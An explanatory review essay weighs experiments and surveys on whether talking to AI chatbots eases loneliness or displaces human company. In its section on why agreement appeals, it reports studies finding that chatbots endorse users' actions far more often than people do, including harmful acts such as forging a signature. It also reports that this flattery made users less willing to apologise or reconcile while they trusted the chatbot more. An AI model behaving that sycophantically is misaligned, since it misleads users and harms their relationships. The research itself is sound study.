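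People can prefer human sympathy and still find the AI's words better. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and to choose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They chose a human 58% of the time, although about a quarter of them chose the AI for most of their situations. Participants then rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for how heard they felt.

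The human replies in that study came from strangers recruited online, and the AI's lead was smaller against better human writers. In another of Wenger's experiments, research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI led by over 0.8 points. The lead was only about 0.2 points in an experiment that used replies from crisis responders and other writers whom raters had judged highly empathic. None of the experiments compared the AI with a close friend.

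In Raveendhran and Foulk's bookshop experiment, identical words left people less distressed when they were labelled as coming from an AI, which conflicts with Rubin's result. The difference may depend on the kind of trouble people are in. Someone who has just been told off may be glad of comfort that no other person sees them receive, whereas someone who is lonely or grieving may want above all to matter to somebody.

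### Why agreement appeals

Lonely people tend to watch for signs of rejection, so a reply that takes their side can spare them the hurt they were expecting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many contributors found the chatbot's flattery irritating, but people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose. One contributor worried that such people come to feel justified in pulling away from friends who are trying to help. Because the contributors chose to post, their accounts cannot show how common either experience is.

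Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how readily chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. Across 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When users described harmful conduct, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, the models endorsed it 47% of the time. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the rates may now differ.

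The researchers then had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other disapproved. People who talked to the agreeable version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who read a single reply about an imaginary dispute. Those who read an agreeable reply were 21% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 28% less willing in another. In participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

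Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as decent and reasonable, and that an agreeable reply confirms this without requiring them to change. Many also mistook agreement for fairness and described the chatbot as "objective" or "honest". The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had little sign that anything was missing. Knowing that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

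The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show how people would have felt if they had talked to nobody. The researchers also measured intentions but did not check who later reconciled. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the conflicts in the live conversations were fairly minor by design. Participants were not chosen for being lonely, but the result matters for lonely people because losing a friend over a quarrel does more harm to someone who has only two or three.

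### What friends and therapists add

People are drawn to chatbots for many of the same reasons they are drawn to good listeners, who are patient and slow to criticise, so the appeal of a chatbot is not in itself a sign of harm. The psychologist Carl Rogers argued in 1957 that therapists need to show clients "unconditional positive regard", an acceptance that does not depend on what the client reveals. Many therapists begin by showing this acceptance because people hide things when they expect criticism.

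Accepting a person is different from endorsing what they have done. A therapist can tell a man that she understands why his brother's remark hurt him, then ask what the brother might have meant. A chatbot could do the same, but the agreeable one in Cheng's experiments was built to approve of the user's actions. Ong argues that "human connection requires exposure to real-world disagreement and feedback."

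Friends also have troubles of their own. When a friend rings in tears, a lonely person gets the chance to help, and Ong points out that support between people builds a relationship that either can draw on later. A chatbot never needs help, so its user owes it nothing but misses this chance. Therapists end the session, and the client then has a week to try things out with other people. Most therapy is supposed to finish once the client can manage without it.

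How much these differences matter depends on what the person needs. On the anniversary of a death, a mourner may want only to talk about the person who died, and a listener who neither argues nor asks for anything may suit them very well. Disagreement matters more when someone describes a quarrel and the other person isn't there to give their side. Whether a listener has needs of their own and whether sessions end matter more over months than over one bad evening, particularly for adolescents, who are still learning how to keep friends. Ong worries that people who take every problem to an AI will not develop the skills to handle problems themselves, a risk he calls "emotional offloading". So far this worry rests mainly on an analogy with students who let AI write their essays.

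### When there is nobody else

Some lonely and grieving people have no friend or therapist to turn to instead of a chatbot. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI can express empathy without the biases that affect humans, and that this could improve people's lives despite serious pitfalls. People sympathise more easily with those they love than with strangers, so a person with no close ties is likely to receive the least sympathy. Wenger and colleagues see the most promise for empathic AI where good human support is unavailable. A friend would be better, but for a housebound man who has outlived his friends, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all.

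This argument is weaker for people who could find a listener but might stop looking. Shi and colleagues describe a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about them fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. These preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. ChatGPT had no special instructions to provide emotional support, so ordinary use was enough to shift people's stated preferences, though they may not have acted on them.

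## Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

A friendly chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. But in most trials that ran for weeks and had a suitable comparison group, people who talked to a chatbot ended up no less lonely than people who did something else, and in the largest trial they ended up lonelier. Few participants were severely lonely, so these results may not apply to the people who most need company.

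### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people rated their loneliness before and after a fifteen-minute activity. Some participants chatted with "Jessie", a companion that the researchers had built on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Another group chatted with Jessie posing as a human. Others chatted with another participant, used YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. The researchers measured loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored out of 100.

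| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with Jessie and chatting with a person both reduced loneliness by about 7 points. The person was a stranger from an online work site, so this does not mean that a chatbot helps as much as a friend. The advantage over YouTube is less certain, because YouTube users also became slightly less lonely, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance in a group of only 37. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a check that seems to have confused them, but the results held when they included those people.

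Much of the relief came from the friendly manner that makes people feel heard. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, Jessie, by then running on GPT-4, lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. The same model lowered it by only 2.1 points when instructed to be formal and impersonal. A version that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference to loneliness.

People who answer questions about loneliness before a chat may guess that the researchers expect an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which they asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Those who had chatted with Jessie had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. Participants could still have guessed the purpose, but the immediate relief has appeared in several experiments with different designs.

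### A week of daily conversations

De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people chat for fifteen minutes a day for a week with a version of Jessie that could remember earlier conversations. A control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half a day. People were on average 5.9 points less lonely after their daily chat than before it. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely after chatting than the control group was.

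Over the week, loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, who had no chatbot. If the relief had lasted until the next day and built up, loneliness would have fallen faster in the chatbot group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring. In his 2026 review, De Freitas describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

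A person can get momentary relief from loneliness without lasting change, or the reverse. Researchers measure relief by asking people how they feel just before and just after a conversation, and lasting change by repeating a set of questions weeks apart, often about how frequently they feel left out or lack company. A man who lives alone might feel better every evening while he talks to a chatbot and still say at the end of the month that he often feels left out, because the rest of his day is the same. The easier evenings are worth something to him, but we can learn little from them about whether he will be less lonely next month.

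### A chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues tested for lasting change by randomly assigning 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, some students texted another first-year student they did not know; others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to behave like a caring friend; and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

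Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who chatted with a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this short-term relief did not make them any less lonely than the journal writers over the two weeks.

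Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners, but the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. Li thinks people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. The trial did not test this idea separately, and a fellow student can also offer things that Sam could not, such as an invitation to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

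De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may explain part of the human partners' advantage, but it cannot explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. If Sam did not remember earlier conversations, that might explain it, since it is hard to form a friendship with someone who forgets what you have told them.

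### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer, but without conversation. The 155 people who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

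The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, which the researchers measured with a 20-item UCLA scale, or on a separate questionnaire about their social lives. However, a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). The immediate effects in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments were mostly smaller than that. The Replika result is therefore evidence against a large lasting effect, but a small one could have gone undetected.

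Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than people who played word games. After a week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but had gone by day 21. Users may have enjoyed the conversations and wanted more company, or the conversations may have reminded them of company they lacked. Participants were not asked whether they wanted it from people or from Replika.

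Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on the questionnaire about their social lives. A user's belief that a companion chatbot has improved their relationships is therefore weak evidence that it has.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial with 981 people. The researchers came from MIT and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions and asked them all to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

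The conditions combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. Some followed daily prompts on personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for. Others followed daily prompts on impersonal matters, such as how historical events had shaped technology, or talked about whatever they liked.

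On average, participants ended the month less lonely and socialised less with other people, but both changes were tiny. The coefficient was −0.02 for each, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the time of year could have caused both. Taking part in a study may also have an effect, since the control group in the week-long experiment with Jessie became less lonely just by answering questions.

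The trial gives better evidence on how the versions of ChatGPT differ. At the same level of daily use, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 lower on loneliness than those who used text, and people who used the engaging voice scored 0.03 lower. Both voice groups were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People who discussed personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but were less dependent.

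With heavier use, the advantages of voice shrank. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than longer use of text was. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, which is unexpected if intimate conversations are the main risk.

The voice results depend partly on how the researchers adjusted for time. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so the researchers compared people who had used it for similar lengths of time. But a text user who spends six minutes a day is keener than most text users, while six minutes is typical with the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore compares somewhat different kinds of people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment. It probably also favours the voices, because longer use went with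 more loneliness.

### Why heavy users were lonelier

In the same trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it more compulsively. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, and the coefficients were again small: 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for compulsive use.

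These results are correlations, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the number of minutes. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week of the trial. She starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night and finishes the month lonelier than she began. She would add to the correlation even if the conversations had comforted her. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up came later.

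Long conversations could also cause loneliness, for example by taking up evenings that people would have spent with friends. Both explanations may be true. 404 Media reports that Dunigan Folk, a co-author of Li's, and his colleagues followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and vice versa. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for thirty, and see whether the second group ended up lonelier.

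### A month of personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a French experiment with 12,365 adults. The researchers asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed their conversations but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group.

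*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) tested two opposing predictions made in advance. Daily conversations might help people put their concerns into words and cope with them, or they might encourage people to dwell on their problems. The results fit the second prediction better. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may also reinforce grievances and make people less inclined to ring someone or go out. This would be consistent with Cheng's experiments on agreeable chatbots, in which people became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. But the French team did not see the conversations, so it could not check what the chatbots had told people.

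This trial is the strongest evidence that daily personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier, because it was large and assigned participants at random. The average effect may still be small, since Fréget and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in their own lives. The participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

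The control group had no new daily task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about personal matters every day. A group that wrote about the same matters in a diary would have helped separate the two. In Fang and colleagues' trial, where everyone used ChatGPT, those who followed personal prompts also ended slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked. This suggests daily reflection may contribute to loneliness.

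However, De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without the app, and felt more connected to their university. Some products may therefore have a lasting benefit, although another daily activity might have helped these students just as much. But in other recent trials, Kirk and colleagues found no benefit for wellbeing, and Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks.

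### Why the trials seem to disagree

The trials seem to contradict each other partly because they lasted for different lengths of time and compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 227 | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Fell right after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | Answering questions only | Fell after each chat, with no extra fall over the week |
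| Li's trial (UBC) | 296 | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Fell no more than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Fell slightly, for unknown reasons |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | Rose |

Timing explains much of the conflict. Researchers who questioned people straight after a chat usually found relief, while those who waited weeks mostly found none they could attribute to the chatbot. De Freitas reports that his team's companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did in the short term, but after two weeks in Li's trial, students who had used the chatbot were no better off than those who had kept a journal. Timing does not explain everything, since the students with the wellness companion were still less lonely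 after six weeks.

The choice of comparison also affects how useful a chatbot looks. Fifteen minutes of doing nothing made people lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would have looked good by comparison. Word games and journals are more demanding comparisons, and a fellow student is more demanding still. The most relevant comparison for any user is what they would otherwise have done. If a student might have texted a classmate, Li's result is a reason to text the classmate instead. For someone who would have sat alone all evening, the group that did nothing is a closer match, but that experiment lasted only fifteen minutes.

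Many participants were not very lonely at the start. The average student in Li's trial rarely felt deeply isolated, according to Petrova, and Fang and colleagues' participants started with an average loneliness score of 2.2 on the scale of 1 to 4. People who are hardly lonely have little room to improve, so these trials could have missed a benefit for people who are very lonely.

The loneliest participants in Fang and colleagues' trial tended to have lower loneliness scores by the end, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped them. Some people score high because they answer during a bad week, and they usually score closer to average the next time, whatever they do in between.

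Chatbots could also be less useful to severely lonely people. Masi's review found that chronically lonely people benefited most from therapies that challenged their mistaken expectations of others, and a chatbot that agrees with those expectations would reinforce them. For the same reason, Li's result may not apply to them. Texting a stranger may be enough for a student who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody, but not for someone who has long expected rejection.

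### Older and severely lonely people

Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's trial, says in UBC's article that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, because these people have fewer chances to meet others than students do. This is plausible, but few good trials have tested it. There seems to be no large randomised trial of a current chatbot among older people who live alone, or among people of any age selected for severe or long-lasting loneliness.

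The 2026 meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 95 people using an AI agent or robot and 95 in control groups. The average result was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with anything from a large benefit to serious harm. Their results also differed from one another far more than chance would explain.

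The most relevant trial of lonely older people tested a small talking robot rather than AI conversation. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82. Half of them had the robot at home for four weeks, while the others waited. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group improved by 3.1 points more than the waiting group, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 5.9.

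When a woman told the robot about her day, a human operator listened to the message and wrote a personal reply, which the robot spoke aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The operators worked in shifts, so she heard from different strangers at any hour, about five or six times a day on average. The trial is therefore better evidence for frequent human contact through a friendly device than for a chatbot. It does show that very old people living alone will use such a device, which some people doubt.

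Conversation may not be necessary to reduce loneliness. Murayama and Takase cite two earlier trials in which loneliness fell among older people in residential care or hospital who spent time with a robot dog (AIBO) or a robot seal (Paro). In the Paro trial, the difference between the groups was 7 points on the same scale. A trial of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in care homes found no significant change.

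Studies of voice assistants often lack a comparison group that doesn't use one. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain. Both groups talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with the more elaborate routine. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* describes a study in which loneliness fell more with a video assistant than with an audio one. Such studies can help designers choose between versions, but they cannot show whether loneliness would have fallen as much without an assistant.

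Other studies are larger but not randomised, or too small to be useful. Among 291 older adults living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later, but people who were already feeling better may have used it more. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. Without a similar group who had no chatbot, such a decline could have other causes. At the other extreme, a Chinese comparison of ChatGPT with mindfulness therapy for people over 60 ended with four people in the ChatGPT group and eight in the other, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*

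Isolated people can also benefit from fairly simple human contact. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2021 trial by Maninder Kahlon and others in which trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, depending on each person's preference. Loneliness fell over four weeks. A trial that gave some isolated people a chatbot, some a caller and some neither would test Dunn's suggestion directly. It would also show how much people lose when a chatbot replaces a caller, which matters to any charity or health service with too few callers.

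## Does chatbot use take the place of human company?

Chatbots probably take the place of some human company, though the average effect looks small. In a French trial, people who had daily personal conversations with a chatbot ate more dinners alone, and in an American trial, people who gave up AI saw others more often. But people who are already lonely are more likely to turn to chatbots, so surveys of users can make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

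### Selection and displacement

People who use chatbots mainly for company tend to report lower wellbeing than people who use them for other things. This could be because people who are already lonely choose chatbots, which do them neither good nor harm (selection). It could also be because chatbots replace contact with other people and leave users lonelier (social displacement).

Even short conversations with a chatbot could displace human company. One may ease loneliness just enough that the person no longer rings a friend, which would matter if Cacioppo was right that loneliness exists to push people towards company. A chatbot can also answer a question that someone would otherwise have asked a neighbour.

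Both explanations predict that users will be lonelier than other people, so a single survey cannot tell them apart. Other kinds of study can.

| What researchers do | What selection predicts | What displacement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Survey people once | Users are lonelier | Users are lonelier |
| Survey the same people repeatedly | Loneliness rises first, then chatbot use | Chatbot use rises first, then loneliness |
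| Assign people to start using a chatbot | No change in human contact | Less human contact |
| Assign people to stop | No change in human contact | More human contact |

Both can also be true of the same person. A widower might download a companion chatbot because he is lonely, then turn down an invitation because he would rather stay in and talk to it.

### A survey of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

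People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower wellbeing than others who used them just as intensively. The researchers found the same pattern when they identified companionship use from people's descriptions or from their chats. The gap was wider among heavier users and among people who told the chatbots more about themselves, but only when the researchers went by people's stated main reason.

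Some of these results suggest that isolated people seek out chatbots for company. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to say they used the chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to them. The chance of naming companionship rose modestly, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in the size of someone's close circle. Among the conversations in which users disclosed the most, about 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Many of these users had probably been struggling before they started using the chatbots.

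The wellbeing score also makes selection hard to rule out. Three of its six questions concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with little company would tend to score low whatever their chatbots did.

However, loneliness may not be what draws people into the closest bonds with AI. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American users of AI for social purposes into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and closer to someone, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. If lonely people were much more likely to form close bonds, and the bonds did nothing to relieve their loneliness, the most attached group should have been much lonelier than the rest. Loneliness may play only a small part, or the bonds may relieve some of the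 loneliness that led people to form them.

### Which changes first?

Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people several times. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this with more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that they ran four surveys at four-month intervals. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey.

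People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, as selection predicts. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated by the next survey, as displacement predicts. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore each increase the other.

The evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness is weaker than the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use. It came from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. Dunn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change something as stable as people's overall sense of connection. That is reasonable, but the link may also be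 a chance result, since it appeared on one measure and not the other. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as break-ups and house moves. A slower change, such as a friendship that fades over months, could still have increased both chatbot use and isolation. Both measures also record how people feel, so the study cannot show whether heavier users saw less of other people.

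### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked about time spent with people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and they used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them.

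After adjusting for people's wellbeing at the start and their chatbot use at the end, the researchers found a direct link between early intensity of use and later wellbeing of −0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. An indirect link through continued use was also about −0.03. Even if both were real, someone who began as a much heavier user than average would be only slightly worse off a year later.

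The evidence for displacement comes from a separate calculation, which multiplies two links. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The indirect effect of chatbot use through human contact is the product:

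−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The result was similar for companionship use and for self-disclosure. An effect of this size would be far too small for most people to notice. Human contact accounts for perhaps a quarter of the total link between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing, since the link that remained after the researchers allowed for contact (−0.06) was three times the size of the indirect effect. The paper nevertheless concludes that reduced contact mainly explains the association, because the remaining link was not statistically significant.

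A more serious problem is that the second survey measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, and the first had not asked about human contact. A man who falls out with his flatmates in the eleventh month might see fewer people, feel worse and start chatting to a character every night. In the data, he would look just like someone whose chatbot use had driven his flatmates away. If the first survey had measured human contact, the researchers could have checked whether heavy users later saw people less than before.

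Zhang and colleagues also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because people had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use, and were more often single. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for what happened to the missing people afterwards. Some may have made new friends and been too busy to fill in surveys, and others may have withdrawn from everything except the app.

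### Assigning people to start

Random assignment addresses selection bias because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Before their trial of daily personal conversations with a chatbot, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) set out two opposing predictions about human contact in *Pre-Analysis Plan*. If the conversations helped people cope with their feelings, they might become more sociable, eating fewer meals alone and meeting friends more often. The opposite would happen if the chatbot became a comfortable alternative to people.

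The results favoured the second prediction. Fréget and colleagues found that, after 28 days, people assigned to the conversations ate more dinners alone than the control group. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family. Selection cannot explain the extra solitary dinners, because participants did not choose their group. Although participants reported their own meals and meetings and knew which group they were in, people probably count dinners more accurately than they rate feelings.

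Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the task was only one brief conversation a day. The conversations may instead have changed how people felt about seeing others, perhaps by reinforcing grievances. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues expected this mainly among people who noticed that the chatbot favoured their own view of a conflict.

### Assigning people to stop

To test whether chatbots displace human company, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked whether anyone had messaged ChatGPT from another device.

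Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people about four places down the loneliness ranking. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. The gap in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not measurably change.

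The effect on loneliness persisted two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then the two-week group reported using AI less than the others did, although the records some participants shared showed no clear difference.

These people were not obviously replacing friends with a chatbot. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Even a small request, such as asking for a recipe, can lead to a half-hour phone call. In written answers about their social lives, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI, while 42% noticed little or no change.

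Daily time on AI made no difference to how much loneliness fell when people stopped using it. If chatbots displaced people mainly by taking up time, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become part of these users' routines, so someone who had long ago stopped asking coworkers for help may have had more of those conversations to regain.

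Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and those in the two-week group may have expected to feel less lonely. They also stood to earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. But if expectation explained the whole result, their reported mood and wellbeing would probably have improved too. The two-week group was also more likely to complete the final survey (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group), but correcting for this gave similar results.

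The experiment is less informative about people who depend on a companion chatbot. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regards a chatbot as a close friend would probably refuse. Without the chatbot, that person might see other people more often, or might lose the only company they had.

### Practising for real conversations

A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, who asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had practised were more likely to go on to have the conversation. They rated it no differently from the other group, which suggests that practising with an encouraging chatbot had not set them up for disappointment.

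Dunn thinks practice helps mainly because people work out how to begin. A daughter who has avoided her father since her mother's funeral may know what she wants to tell him but not how to start. Practising with a chatbot differs from using one for companionship because it prepares her to talk to a particular person and ends when she calls him. It also differs from asking a chatbot who was right in a quarrel. In Cheng's experiments, chatbots that agreed with people made them less willing to make peace.

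Less structured practice with a chatbot could make human company harder rather than easier. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that AI support may comfort lonely students while its ease makes real conversations feel more uncomfortable. After months with a chatbot that never interrupts or takes offence, a student might find group conversation harder. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, three weeks with Replika made no significant difference to people's social lives, which gives little support to either possibility.

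### The connected and the isolated

Some researchers worry that chatbots will widen the gap between people with plenty of company and people with little. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends use companion chatbots intensively, which reduces the human contact they still have and leaves them lonelier. Yutong Zhang, who led both Character.AI studies, calls the companions a "social snack" that eases loneliness briefly without meeting the need behind it.

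The first Character.AI survey gives this argument less support than Stanford's article suggests. The article reports that intense use was linked to poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, especially if they wanted companionship. But Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing about equally in people with many close ties and people with few. A model without this difference fitted their data about 6.5 times better than a model with it.

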